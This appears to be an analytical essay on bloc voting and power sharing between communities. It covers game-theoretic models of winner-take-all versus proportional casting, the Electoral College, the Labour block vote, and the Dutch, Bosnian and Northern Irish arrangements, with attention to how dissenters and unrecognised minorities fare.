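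But all the groups can end up worse off as a result. Suppose A, B and C face three votes like the one on P, and each takes one turn in C's position. In each vote, two communities favour the proposal by 60 to 40 and the third opposes it by 90 to 10. Each community has 100 members, so its members can get their way at most 300 times across the three votes. The number of times A's members get their way depends on the rules as follows.

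| | B and C divide their units | B and C act as blocs |
|---|---|---|
| A divides its units | 170 | 130 |
| A acts as a bloc | 210 | 130 |

If all three communities divide their units, each gets 170. A can raise its total to 210 by becoming a bloc while the others keep dividing, which leaves B and C with 110 each. B and C have the same incentive, but if all three become blocs, each gets 130. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each community's best individual choice leaves them all worse off than if they had all divided.

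A's dissenters have much more at stake than the totals show. Over the three votes, A's members are in its minority 90 times (40 + 40 + 10). They get their way 80 of those times if every community divides its units, 10 times if all are blocs, and never if A alone is a bloc. When A alone switches from dividing its units to voting as a bloc, its total rises from 170 to 210 because its majorities gain 120 wins while its dissenters lose 80.

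Kikuchi and Koriyama also identify the rules that avoid the dilemma. An arrangement is efficient if no other arrangement would make some group better off without making another worse off. Any efficient arrangement must maximise some weighted sum of the groups' payoffs, Σqᵢπᵢ, where qᵢ is the weight on group i and πᵢ is its payoff. This sum equals E[d × Σqᵢθᵢ], where d is the decision and θᵢ is the group's internal margin. It is largest when d always has the same sign as Σqᵢθᵢ, so a larger margin within a group has to count for proportionally more. The winner-take-all rule can't achieve this because a group casts the same vote whether its members split 51 to 49 or 99 to 1. Since no group gains by changing its rule alone, they suggest that groups need a way to commit themselves jointly.

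The side with fewer members can win. Kikuchi and Koriyama show that the model still works if θ measures how much a group's members gain in total from a proposal. An agent that sums utilities can side with a minority that has more at stake, as in the two-issue case. A bloc agent that did this would cast the majority's units against the majority.

Individuals who have not yet formed groups face the same temptation. In *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Gelman shows that some voters can increase their power by forming a coalition, but that this reduces the average power of the whole electorate. In his simple model, a coalition's members have the most power when its size is about 1.4 times the square root of the number of voters. With 300 voters, that is about 24 people, so a community of 100 is much larger than its members' voting power alone would justify.

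The dilemma depends on the heavier side winning outright, which doesn't always happen in bargains. Suppose the communities instead adopt P in proportion to the units behind it. They would adopt two thirds of P if all acted as blocs and 43 percent if all divided their units. If opinions in different communities are unrelated and equally likely to lean either way, and members' losses grow in proportion to the distance between the outcome and what they want, members of every community do better on average when all act as blocs than when all divide their units. The communities then have no shared reason to give up bloc casting, although A's dissenters would still be better off if A divided its units.

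### A small community can lose from proportional casting

All groups can gain by leaving the winner-take-all rule, but the plain proportional rule doesn't always benefit every group. Kikuchi and Koriyama illustrate this with three American states, weighted by their electoral votes, that decide between two options. The states' margins are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The table gives each state's payoff π.

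| State | Weight | All act as blocs | All proportional | Popular vote | All margins count equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 29 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.343 | 0.271 |
| New York | 29 | 0.250 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.271 |
| Wyoming | 3 | 0.250 | 0.034 | 0.008 | 0.271 |

When all three states vote as blocs, any two can outvote the third, so Wyoming has as much influence with 3 votes as Florida has with 29. Each state's voters get their way 62.5 percent of the time. Under the proportional rule, Wyoming's few votes rarely change the outcome, and its voters get their way 51.7 percent of the time, little better than a coin toss. A small religious community that bargains with two large ones would have the same reason to oppose the proportional rule.

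In the last column, every state does better than under the winner-take-all rule, but the large states give up most of their weight. If Florida's voters split 60 to 40, Florida casts 14.6 votes for one side and 14.4 for the other, a lead of 0.2. With the same split, Wyoming casts 1.6 and 1.4, which is also a lead of 0.2. Large communities may find this hard to accept, even though the model predicts they would benefit.

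The small state's problem disappears when there are enough groups. Kikuchi and Koriyama prove that with many groups and independent, symmetric opinions, every group does better if all use the proportional rule than if all use any other single rule. Their working paper simulated ten billion elections with 50 states and the District of Columbia, and all 51 did better under proportional casting than under winner-take-all. The gains were small. The chance for a voter in a state with three electoral votes rose from about 50.6 to 50.7 percent, and for a Californian from 61.8 to 63.1 percent.

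### Dissenters' chances

π is an average over a whole group, so these results don't show how dissenters fare. When A's majority wins on P, A's payoff is 0.2, the average for 60 members who get 1 and 40 who get −1. Kikuchi and Koriyama don't calculate dissenters' chances separately, but this is easy to do with their model.

Suppose a home community and two others have equal weight. The other two communities' margins are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The home majority leads by t, so t = 0.2 for a 60/40 split and 0.8 for a 90/10 split.

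If all three communities vote as blocs, the home agent casts its full weight for the majority's position. The dissenters get their way only if both of the other communities vote against that majority, which has a probability of ½ × ½ = 25 percent. The size of the majority does not affect this probability.

If all three are proportional, the dissenters get their way when the other two margins sum to less than −t, which has probability (2 − t)²/8. This is 40.5 percent for t = 0.2 and 18 percent for t = 0.8.

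If the home community alone is a bloc, it contributes a lead of 1 instead of t, so the dissenters' chance is (2 − 1)²/8 = 12.5 percent. If the home community alone is proportional, the other two blocs either agree and decide the vote, or cancel each other out. If they cancel out, the home majority wins however small its lead, so the dissenters' chance stays at 25 percent.

| Communities that act as blocs | Chance for a 40% minority | Chance for a 20% minority | Chance for a 10% minority |
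|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| None | 40.5% | 24.5% | 18% |
| Only the other two | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Only the home community | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Proportional casting everywhere thus helps large minorities and hurts small ones. The break-even point is where (2 − t)²/8 = ¼, or t = 2 − √2 ≈ 0.59, which corresponds to a minority of about 21 percent. A small minority, like the 10 supporters of P in C, can add little weight to its side, so it relies on other communities to outvote the majority in its own. Those communities help it more when they vote as blocs, because a slim majority in each is then enough to direct that community's full weight.

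The table also suggests that dissenters gain little by changing only their own community's rule if the other communities vote as blocs. Switching to proportional casting then leaves their chance at 25 percent. If the other communities already divide their units, the same switch raises a 40 percent minority's chance from 12.5 to 40.5 percent.

How much a bloc hurts its dissenters depends partly on the number of communities. Suppose there are four equal communities and the other three vote as blocs. If the fourth divides its weight in proportion to its members' views, it can never change the result, because one side always leads by at least one full community among the other three. Its dissenters and its majority then each get their way 50 percent of the time. If it votes as a bloc instead, dissenters get their way about 31 percent of the time and the majority about 69 percent. Dissenters would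 gain a lot from switching to proportional voting, but only by making their community powerless, so its majority is unlikely to agree.

Whether communities vote as blocs or proportionally matters less to dissenters when many communities take part. With 101 equal communities, dissenters get their way about 46 percent of the time if every community votes as a bloc. If every community votes proportionally, a 40 percent minority gets its way about 49 percent of the time and a 10 percent minority about 44 percent.

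When three communities switch together, a typical member's chance of getting the outcome they want rises from 62.5 to 63.5 percent, as in the last column of the table for Florida, New York and Wyoming. This is an average over all possible splits within their own community. The chance rises from 25 to about 35 percent for members in the minority on a given vote, and falls from 75 to about 73 percent for those in the majority. In this case, the joint gain that Kikuchi and Koriyama prove therefore goes entirely to dissenters. If members take turns in the minority, everybody benefits in the long run. But if the same people form the majority on almost every vote, they would be slightly worse off and have a reason to keep the bloc.

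### When dissent is shared across communities

These chances assume that an opinion's popularity in one community is unrelated to its popularity in the others. That is unrealistic for many moral disputes, since the same argument or event can influence people in every community. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (Kirsch and Toth, 2021) describes a simple case in which each community's margin is the sum of a shared influence and a local one. These influences are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between −½ and ½. Applying this case to three equal communities gives dissenters the following chances. The rows labelled "unrelated" use margins with the same distribution but no shared influence.

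| Dissenters at home | Opinions elsewhere | All blocs | All proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% minority | unrelated | 25% | 37% |
| 40% minority | partly shared | 21% | 27% |
| 10% minority | unrelated | 25% | 9% |
| 10% minority | partly shared | 1% | 0% |

When opinion is shared across communities, dissenters do worse under both rules, because people who disagree with their own majority probably disagree with the other majorities too. Shared opinion also shrinks the advantage of proportional casting for a 40 percent minority from 12 points to 6. A 10 percent minority has almost no chance of winning under either rule. If every community had the same split, dissenters would lose every vote, since they would be a minority of the whole population.

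Large minorities don't always do better under the proportional rule. If both of the other communities always lean its way, a 40 percent minority wins every vote when all communities cast as blocs and 98 percent of votes when all cast proportionally. If the other two communities always have the same margin, unrelated to the home community's, the minority wins 50 percent of votes with blocs and 45 percent with proportional casting. Before campaigning for the proportional rule, a dissenter should find out how other communities tend to divide on the issues she cares about.

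Another option is to change the communities' weights rather than how they cast them. For example, P would fail if C had more weight than A and B combined, but C would then decide every other matter too. *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting* (2012) notes that no set of weights can guarantee that a council of blocs agrees with the popular vote. Kirsch and Toth instead look for weights that minimize the expected squared gap between the two. For large populations, these weights are proportional to population if opinions in different groups are unrelated. If opinions are partly shared, each group should also get the same fixed amount, which favours small groups.

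When opinions are almost completely shared, nearly any weights do equally well, because all the groups vote the same way. Kirsch and Toth (2021) obtain a similar result in *Optimal Weights in a Two-Tier Voting System with Mean-Field Voters*, using a different model of how voters influence each other. If the groups form two opposed clusters, only the difference between the clusters' total weights matters. Reweighting therefore does nothing for people who are in the minority in every community.

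### The Electoral College

American presidential elections are an example of bloc casting. The Constitution lets each state decide how to allocate its electoral votes. The states used various methods at first, but by 1832 nearly all had adopted winner-take-all, and 48 of the 50 use it today. Kikuchi and Koriyama would predict this, although a party that controls a state also has an interest in giving its own candidate every vote.

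In 2024, Kamala Harris won 54.1 percent of the vote in Colorado and received all ten of its electoral votes. Donald Trump won 1.38 million votes there, 43.1 percent of the total, and received no electoral votes, whereas a proportional split would have given him about four. A state's number of electors depends mostly on its population, so Trump's supporters in Colorado helped increase the number of electoral votes cast against him. Across the country, bloc casting can reverse the result, as it does for P. In 2000 and 2016, the winner of the Electoral College lost the national popular vote.

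Maine and Nebraska give two electoral votes to the statewide winner and one to the winner of each congressional district. This can help dissenters who live close together, but a minority spread evenly across the state still gets nothing, because each district is winner-take-all. Kikuchi and Koriyama study a slightly different version, in which each state gives two votes to its majority and divides the rest proportionally. In their simulation, every state did better under this method than under winner-take-all. The payoff of a state with three votes rose by 48 percent and California's by 6 percent.

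Colorado considered going further in 2004. Amendment 36 would have divided its electoral votes in proportion to the popular vote, starting with that year's election, while nearly all other states continued to cast theirs as blocs. Voters rejected it by 1,306,834 to 696,770, or 65.2 to 34.8 percent. Kikuchi and Koriyama cite an analysis by Beisbart and Bovens that found the change would have left Coloradans worse off.

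In 2020, however, 52.3 percent of Colorado's voters approved joining the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Its members promise to give all their electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once they control a majority of the Electoral College, so Colorado would not have to give up its bloc vote while most other states kept theirs. The two ballots were 16 years apart and differed in other ways, so they don't prove that the condition changed the result. But a conditional promise is the kind of joint commitment the dilemma requires, and bloc agents could make similar promises if they could check how the other agents cast their units.

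An agreement among only some of the groups can make matters worse. Kikuchi and Koriyama describe work by De Mouzon and colleagues on regional compacts, in which member states give all their electors to the winner of their combined popular vote. Such a compact benefits its members but lowers total welfare unless more than about 64 percent of the states join. The members in effect form a larger bloc, which can override outsiders just as A's majority overrides its dissenters.

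### The union block vote

Many British trade unions affiliate to the Labour Party, and their delegates vote at its annual conference. For most of the twentieth century, each union cast all its votes as a single block, so the votes it held for dissenting members went to the side they opposed. This also affected minorities in the party's leadership contests, where unions, MPs and local parties voted in separate sections. In the 1988 contest for deputy leader, the unions had 40 percent of the vote and the other two sections had 30 percent each. Eric Heffer, a left-wing MP, came last in that contest and third of four in the 1983 contest for leader.

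| Heffer's share of each section | MPs | Local parties | Unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, 1983 | 14.3% | 6.6% | 0.1% |
| Deputy leadership, 1988 | 18.1% | 13.5% | 0.0% |

More than a few union members probably preferred Heffer, but we can't tell from these figures how many did. A candidate with 15 percent support in every union would have received nothing if each union cast its whole vote for its favourite. Disagreement between unions did show up in the totals. In 1988, Roy Hattersley won 78.3 percent of the union section and John Prescott 21.6 percent. A minority view therefore counted only if it was the majority view in at least one union.

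Union members who disagreed with their union's politics could opt out of paying into its political fund, but they could not direct a share of the union's votes to another candidate. Similarly, dissenters in the vote on P can withhold their units and still lose.

Labour abolished the block vote in 1993 under its leader John Smith. Union delegates now have half the votes at conference, down from about 80 percent or more before Tony Blair became leader in 1994. Because the party changed the rule for all unions at once, no union had to divide its votes while its rivals still voted as blocks.

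## What power sharing between communities does to people who do not fit them

When all three communities vote as blocs, A and B can pass P however strongly C objects. If C is an ethnic or religious minority with a history of conflict with the other two, repeated defeats can end in violence. Consociation is meant to prevent this by having leaders of separate communities govern together, usually with vetoes and proportional shares of posts and money. Several countries have had such constitutions for decades, and their experience shows how bargaining between blocs affects people who disagree with their community or belong to none that the constitution recognises.

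### Four protections

The political scientist Arend Lijphart set out the theory most fully in *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977), where he describes four elements. A grand coalition brings the leaders of every major community into government, including those not needed for a majority. A mutual veto lets each community block decisions that threaten its vital interests. Proportionality divides seats, civil service jobs and public money according to each community's size. Autonomy lets each community run some of its own affairs, such as its schools.

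Lijphart expected the leaders of hostile communities to see that open conflict would be ruinous for everyone, and to avoid it by negotiating in private, trading concessions across issues and keeping the most divisive questions away from a vote. In a 1969 article, he called this government by "elite cartel". He did not expect the communities' members to start trusting each other. The arrangement works only if leaders can make concessions without losing their followers, which is easier when members have little contact with other communities and mostly accept what their leaders decide. The theory therefore treats deference as useful for peace, which puts dissenters at a disadvantage.

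| Element | What it protects a community from | What it gives a member against her own leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Grand coalition | Other communities governing without it | Nothing directly, because her leaders take the posts |
| Mutual veto | Laws that harm its vital interests | Nothing, unless dissenters hold enough seats to use the veto |
| Proportionality | Getting less than its share of posts and money | Some seats for dissenters, if shares also apply within the community |
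| Autonomy | Outsiders running its schools or family law | Less protection than before, because her leaders gain power over her |

How the veto affects dissenters depends on whether they want change. When three equal communities with unrelated opinions vote as blocs, dissenters get their way 25 percent of the time. If each community also has a veto, a change needs the support of all three majorities.

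| | No vetoes | Every community has a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Dissenters who oppose a change their majority wants | 25% | 75% |
| Dissenters who want a change their majority opposes | 25% | 0% |

If C had a veto, it could block P. That would give the 80 opponents in A and B the result they want, even though their own agents are voting for P. It would also defeat the 10 supporters in C, who would have won without the veto. A wife who wants the state to limit her community's family tribunal is in the position shown in the second row of the table. If the veto covers family law, her community's leaders can stop the reform even when every other community supports it.

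### Who decides the list of communities

A constitution that shares power between communities needs a way to determine which communities count. In a 1995 essay, Lijphart distinguished predetermination, in which the constitution names them, from self-determination, in which they emerge from people's own choices. The political scientists John McGarry and Brendan O'Leary call the resulting systems corporate and liberal consociation. A corporate system reserves offices or votes for named groups. A liberal system gives parties power in proportion to the votes they win, so an ethnic party gets a share only while people vote for it.

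Lijphart preferred self-determination. A corporate system, which names the communities in advance, requires choosing which ones to leave out and assigning individuals to groups they may not accept. Its fixed shares become outdated as populations change, and they leave no place for people who reject the whole classification. The main argument for such a system is that it gives a firmer guarantee. A community that has just fought a war may refuse to sign a settlement that protects it only as long as its voters stay united and numerous.

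For a bloc agent, this is a choice about how its membership is decided. Under a corporate rule, a register lists the members of A, and A's agent controls 100 units whether or not the 100 people on the register agree with it. Anyone who is not on a register has no agent. Under a liberal rule, the agent represents the people who have chosen it, and a dissenter can move her unit to another agent.

Suppose a council with 15 seats, one for every 20 members, settles disputes among A, B and C. A corporate rule gives each community five seats. The 40 dissenters in A get two of A's seats if A fills them proportionally, but none if A's majority fills them all. Under a liberal rule, the 40 could register their own agent without A's permission and get two seats, leaving A's agent with three. The 10 supporters of P in C are too few for a seat on their own under either rule. They could get one only by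 joining people from other communities, which a corporate register forbids.

The liberal rule has a drawback for the majority and for the other communities. If A's members can leave as soon as they dislike a deal, B and C can't rely on what A's agent promises and will offer less in return. Communities could reduce this problem by letting members change agents between deals but holding them to deals already made. A dissenter could then leave, but she would still be bound by the deal that made her want to leave.

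### The Netherlands

The Dutch system that Lijphart studied first was close to the liberal form. From the late nineteenth century until the 1960s, Catholics, orthodox Protestants and socialists each had their own parties, trade unions, newspapers and, later, broadcasters. The two religious groups also had their own schools. A looser, mostly liberal group used institutions open to everyone. The Dutch called these groups pillars and the arrangement pillarisation. In 1917, their leaders settled two long disputes together. The religious parties got the same public funding for religious schools as state schools had, and the socialists got the vote for all men. The settlement also introduced proportional representation. No law reserved seats for a pillar, and any group that met the conditions for a school could get public money for one.

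Discipline within the pillars came from churches and associations. In 1954, the Catholic bishops forbade Catholics to join the socialist trade union federation or to regularly attend socialist meetings or follow the socialist press and radio. They threatened to withhold the sacraments from those who disobeyed. They also advised against supporting the Labour Party, but set no penalty for doing so. These rules applied to a minority of Catholics who shared the faith but thought that it, or their interests as workers, gave them reason to support the left.

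Conservative Catholics objected instead to the Catholic People's Party's coalition with Labour and its policy on Indonesian independence. Proportional representation let them win seats with a breakaway party, one in 1948 and two in 1952. That party rejoined the main one in 1955, a year after the bishops called for Catholic unity. Electoral law let these dissenters leave the bloc, but it could not protect them from pressure within the Catholic pillar.

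The pillars then weakened quickly. The bishops withdrew their penalties in 1965, as church attendance was falling and television was bringing people programmes made by other pillars. The Catholic People's Party fell from 50 of 150 seats in 1963 to 27 in 1972, and in 1980 it merged with the two main Protestant parties. Historians disagree about how much each cause contributed, but the constitution did little to hinder the change. When Catholics stopped voting along religious lines, the party's share of power fell with its vote, and nobody had to amend a list of recognised groups.

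### Bosnia and Herzegovina

Bosnia has the corporate form of power sharing. The Dayton Agreement, which ended the war there in 1995, contains a constitution that names Bosniacs, Croats and Serbs as "constituent peoples". Everyone else is an "Other", including members of smaller minorities, such as Roma and Jews, and people who declare no affiliation, for example because their parents come from different groups. According to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025), Others fell from 7.9 percent of the population in the 1991 census to 3.7 percent in 2013, or about 130,000 people.

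Bosnia and Herzegovina has two main parts, the Federation of Bosnia and Herzegovina and the Republika Srpska. The Federation elects one Bosniac and one Croat to the state presidency, and the Republika Srpska elects one Serb. The Federation's parliament chooses five Bosniacs and five Croats for the upper house of the state parliament, the House of Peoples, and the Republika Srpska's parliament chooses five Serbs. People who do not identify as Bosniac, Croat or Serb cannot hold any of these posts, and neither can a Serb living in the Federation or a Bosniac living in the Republika Srpska, unless they move.

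Delegates in the House of Peoples can also invoke the vital interest veto. If three of a people's five delegates declare a proposal destructive of their people's vital interests, the proposal needs a majority of each people's delegates to pass. After the 2022 election, the Bosniac delegates came from four parties, none with more than two seats. The largest Croat and Serb parties had three seats each, so each could invoke the veto alone. The other two Croat and two Serb delegates could speak against their own majority, but they could neither invoke the veto nor prevent its use. A's dissenters would be in the same position if they held two of A's five seats.

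A corporate list can also fail the people it is supposed to protect. Any voter in the Federation may vote for either the Bosniac or the Croat seat in the presidency. Bosniacs make up 70 percent of the Federation's population and Croats 22 percent, so if a third of Bosniacs vote for the Croat seat, they outnumber all the Croats. Željko Komšić, who favours equal citizenship over ethnic representation, held the Croat seat for several terms, and the main Croat party complained that he owed it to Bosniac votes. A bargain between AI agents would have the same problem if a register determined whom an agent speaks for but let outsiders choose the agent, so deciding who may instruct an agent is as important as deciding whom it represents.

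#### The Strasbourg cases

Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish, challenged their exclusion at the European Court of Human Rights. The Court ruled for them in 2009. It accepted that the ethnic rules were designed to end a brutal war, but found that by then nothing justified barring the two men from standing for the presidency or the House of Peoples. It also observed that a state can share power between communities without completely excluding everyone else.

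Azra Zornić, who refused to declare any ethnic affiliation, won a similar case in 2014, and Ilijaz Pilav, a Bosniac living in the Republika Srpska, won another in 2016. Pilav belonged to a recognised people, but he lived in the part of the country where only a Serb could stand for the presidency. His case shows that a corporate system can exclude members of the groups it recognises as well as people outside them.

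Slaven Kovačević, a political adviser to Komšić, raised a problem closer to the one dissenters face. He complained that ethnic and territorial rules kept him, as a voter, from choosing the candidates who best represented his views. A Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights agreed by six votes to one in *Kovačević v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2023). The summary of the judgment includes the principle that nobody should have to vote only along prescribed ethnic lines, whatever their political views.

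The Grand Chamber, the Court's highest formation, declared the case inadmissible in June 2025. One ground was Kovačević's conduct, including personal attacks on the Court's president. The other was that he had not shown he was a victim. A claim of discrimination needs somebody in a similar position who is treated better, and Kovačević named voters in the Republika Srpska, who can't vote outside their part of the country either. The European Court of Human Rights' *Publication of the complete text of the judgment concerning Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2025) summarises the objection that he was trying to change the constitutional structure in the general public interest, not vindicate his own rights.

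The decision left *Sejdić and Finci* in place. The Grand Chamber repeated that the rules on who may stand are discriminatory and regretted that Bosnia had not changed them. The judges were also less united than the result suggests. Four thought that the finding of abuse was enough and that the Court should not have decided whether Kovačević was a victim, and a fifth agreed that he was not a victim, but on narrower grounds. Joseph Marko, one of Kovačević's counsel, criticised the decision. *Not a Curtain Drop, but an Abuse of Rights* (2025), a reply on Verfassungsblog, argued that his account left out critical context.

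The distinction between standing for office and voting matters for dissenters because most of them want a representative who shares their views and do not want to hold office themselves. If A's constitution barred Ruth from serving on its council, her complaint would be like Sejdić's. If it only required every member of every community to use their own community's agent, her complaint would be closer to Kovačević's, and a court that followed the Grand Chamber could answer that the same restriction applies to everyone.

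The European Court of Human Rights has continued to protect people who want to stand for office. Zlatan Begić sits in the lower house, which has no ethnic requirements for membership, but he could not become its chair or deputy chair because he declares no affiliation with a constituent people. Two colleagues nominated him in December 2022, but the house did not vote on his nomination. In *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), the Court held that this was discrimination. On the same day, it reached the same conclusion about the posts of president and vice-president of the Federation in *Begić v. Bosnia and Herzegovina (No. 2)* (2026).

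These victories have not changed who holds office. Bosnia has held five general elections under rules that the Court had found discriminatory, most recently on 4 October 2026. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Nationalistische Parteien bei Wahlen in Bosnien-Herzegowina vorne* (2026), voters again chose one Bosniac, one Serb and one Croat for the presidency. International observers criticised the campaign's strong focus on ethnic communities.

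### Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's system is partly liberal and partly corporate. Under the 1998 Good Friday Agreement, parties receive most ministries in proportion to their seats, whatever identity they represent. But each member of the Assembly, the regional legislature, must designate as unionist (in favour of staying in the United Kingdom), nationalist (in favour of a united Ireland) or other. McCulloch's *Written submission* (2021) to an Assembly inquiry called designation the most corporate part of the arrangement and probably the hardest to change.

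Designation matters when a decision needs cross-community support. A measure can get this through parallel consent, which requires a majority of all members voting and majorities of both unionists and nationalists. It can also pass with 60 percent of all members voting, including at least 40 percent of unionists and 40 percent of nationalists. Some decisions always need cross-community support, and 30 of the 90 members can require it for others through a petition of concern.

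The 2022 election returned 37 unionists, 35 nationalists and 18 others. If everybody votes, 23 unionists can block a measure that the other 67 members support, because the remaining 14 unionists fall short of the required 40 percent of their group. The 18 others can't block a measure that everybody else supports, because it passes by 72 to 18. An article in agendaNi, a Northern Irish public affairs magazine, criticises the cross-community vote for excluding the others' votes. This is a slight exaggeration, because those votes count towards the overall total, though never towards the thresholds that usually decide the result.

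A member who dissents within a community therefore has more influence than one who belongs to neither community. If one more unionist supports the measure, making 15, it passes, but a member designated as other makes no difference by changing her vote. This gives people an incentive to stay in a community they disagree with, or to join one on paper. In November 2001, David Trimble narrowly failed to become First Minister because he lacked a majority among unionists. He was elected a few days later, after three members of the Alliance Party, which designates as other, temporarily redesignated as unionists. The rules now let members change designation during a term only if they change party.

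Many people outside the Assembly don't fit the two main categories either. In recent years, more than a third of adults in the Northern Ireland Life and Times Survey have described themselves as neither unionist nor nationalist. In a House of Commons debate reported in Parallel Parliament's *Northern Ireland Political Institutions* (2026), one MP said that "part of me is Unionist and part of me is nationalist". For her, the problem is having to pick only one label.

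#### Reform in 2025 and 2026

Pressure for reform has grown, partly because the system often stops working. The largest unionist party and the largest nationalist party can each prevent a government from forming. As a result, the Assembly was inactive for about 11 of its first 26 years, according to agendaNi's *Local parties back end to mandatory powersharing*. In December 2024, it approved the continuation of post-Brexit trade rules by a simple majority. An Alliance member called this the first major issue on which the votes of members who were neither unionist nor nationalist had counted the same as everyone else's, according to the Alliance Party's *Designation system at Stormont creates democratic deficit, says Armstrong*.

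In December 2025, the Assembly backed an Alliance motion for institutional reform. But agendaNi reports that every unionist who took part voted against it, so the motion lacked cross-community support, which its sponsors wanted to redefine. *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*, also from agendaNi, describes how unionist parties used a petition of concern a few weeks later to defeat a motion seeking observer status in the European Parliament. Unionists could reasonably see closer ties with the EU as a threat to their position in the United Kingdom. Reformers want to limit the petition to its original purpose of protecting rights, and an MP quoted in Westminster Brief's *Northern Ireland Political Institutions* also asked for an end to parallel consent. In May 2026, Alliance published fuller proposals, which include stopping any single party from collapsing the Assembly (Gould, 2026,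 *Stormont*).

One option is a weighted majority without designations. McCulloch argues that it would give all members equal votes and allow alliances to change from issue to issue. The threshold determines how much protection each community keeps. The following table uses the 2022 seats to show how many members of each group would have to vote no to block a measure that everyone else supports.

| Rule | Unionists (37) | Nationalists (35) | Others (18) |
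|---|---|---|---|
| Present cross-community vote | 23 | 22 | Cannot block alone |
| 65% of all members | 32 | 32 | Cannot block alone |
| 60% of all members | 37 | Cannot block alone | Cannot block alone |

With a 65 percent threshold, each main community keeps a veto only if it is nearly united. Six unionists or four nationalists could defeat their own community's veto by supporting the measure. Others would gain equal votes, and dissenters inside both communities would gain power over their leaders' veto. At 60 percent, nationalists would have no veto of their own, and a single unionist dissenter could defeat the unionists' veto. This seems a large change for five votes, and a community that expects to shrink would have good reason to fear it.

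*Reform of a constitutional fundamental*, a legal article, opposes significantly weakening cross-community consent. In *Stormont's voting system is almost certainly unlawful*, the columnist Emerson (2023) worries instead that a weighted majority could end the discrimination against others but still leave the large parties with vetoes. The table supports this for a threshold of 65 percent, although a party would then need almost all of its community behind it to have a veto.

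### Whether exclusion is the price of peace

The Bosnian and Northern Irish cases fit what Agarin, McCulloch and Murtagh (2018), in *Others in Deeply Divided Societies*, call the "exclusion amid inclusion" dilemma. By including the main groups in a conflict, power sharing tends to exclude everyone else. According to 50 Shades of Federalism's *Federalism, Democracy and Inclusion*, institutions favour groups that are large, live close together and can disrupt the state. A peace process has an obvious reason to include people who might otherwise return to fighting, and Roma or citizens of mixed descent seldom pose that threat. Queen's University Belfast's *Exclusion amid Inclusion* goes further, claiming that to stabilise the country, the system must marginalise people who were not directly involved in the conflict.

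Comparative evidence suggests that this problem is not limited to two unusual countries. *Minorities overlooked* (2019) used a new dataset of ethnic groups, and its findings indicate that the smallest minorities can be worse off under power sharing than in countries that require no inclusion at all. Peace negotiators have sometimes tried to reduce this problem. Wise (2018), in *Setting Aside the “Others”*, describes settlements that formally acknowledge smaller minorities within territories set aside for larger ones, because a minority that gains a territory can become a majority that smaller groups there have reason to fear.

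Donald Horowitz, a political scientist and the best-known critic of consociation, doubts that it reliably brings peace. He argues that a leader who compromises becomes vulnerable to rivals in her own community who accuse her of betrayal, a process known as ethnic outbidding. Vetoes then produce deadlock, and no one can remove them without their holders' consent. He recommends elections in which candidates need votes from other communities to win, which gives them a reason to be moderate.

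Northern Ireland gives Horowitz some support. After the Agreement, the Democratic Unionist Party and Sinn Féin, which had taken harder lines, overtook the moderate unionist and nationalist parties that had done most to negotiate it. But the two then governed together and moderated many of their positions. Paul Mitchell, Geoffrey Evans and Brendan O'Leary interpret this as voters wanting a bargain but choosing a tough representative to negotiate it. Members of a community might likewise want a deal but choose a bloc agent known for refusing deals. Dissenters who favour compromise would then have a negotiator less willing to compromise than most of the community.

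Defenders of consociation reply that critics compare it with a harmonious democracy that was never available. Northern Ireland had majority rule from 1921 to 1972, and one unionist party governed throughout. About 3,500 people died in the conflict that began in the late 1960s, compared with roughly 160 security-related deaths in the two decades after 1998. Around 100,000 died in the Bosnian war, which has not resumed. Bell (2018), in *Political Power-sharing and Inclusion*, notes that a place in government gives parties to a conflict a security guarantee that helps them stop fighting, but also lists the criticism that power sharing rewards violence and entrenches divisions. Constitutions alone don't explain the falls in deaths, because ceasefires came before the 1998 Agreement in Northern Ireland and NATO sent about 60,000 troops to Bosnia.

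Wolff and Cordell list eight classic consociations in *Power sharing*. Switzerland, Austria, the Netherlands and, so far, Belgium have had long periods of stability, but Lebanon, Cyprus, Fiji and Malaysia have not. Lebanon, Cyprus and Fiji reserved offices or seats for named communities, whereas Switzerland, Austria and the Netherlands relied mostly on parties and custom. This is only weak evidence for the liberal form, because there are just eight cases and the communities that fear each other most are the most likely to insist on fixed guarantees.

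The reply is a much stronger defence of vetoes and guaranteed places for communities that have fought each other than of excluding everybody else. Bosnia could add three seats for Others to the House of Peoples without removing anyone's veto, because a proposal under veto would still need a majority in each of the Bosniac, Croat and Serb delegations. Letting Begić chair the lower house would require more adjustment, since the chair and deputy chairs try to broker agreements when a vote lacks enough support from one part of the country, but it is hard to see how his refusal to declare an ethnicity endangers the peace.

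Liberal reforms don't help all outsiders equally. 50 Shades of Federalism's *The Discrimination of the “Others” in Bosnia and Herzegovina* offers two models: direct election of representatives for the smallest minorities, or the abolition of ethnic quotas. Abolition suits a citizen like Zornić, who wants no ethnic label. If Roma are too few to win a seat in open competition, they might get nothing from abolition, and reserved seats might serve them better. Similarly, if a community replaced its fixed membership list with free registration, the change would help dissenters numerous enough to support an agent more than those who are not, like the 10 in C.

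Narrower vetoes could also reduce the harm. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's constitutional advisers, recommended in 2005 that Bosnia limit the vital interest veto to matters of particular importance to each people, mainly language, education and culture. It saw the threat of a veto as the main problem, because politicians would not put a proposal to a vote if they expected a veto. It also warned that the veto gave a strong position to the delegation least willing to compromise. Under a narrower veto, dissenters who want change on ordinary matters, such as taxes or roads, would need only a majority. Those who want to change how their own community runs its schools would gain nothing, because education would remain subject to the veto.

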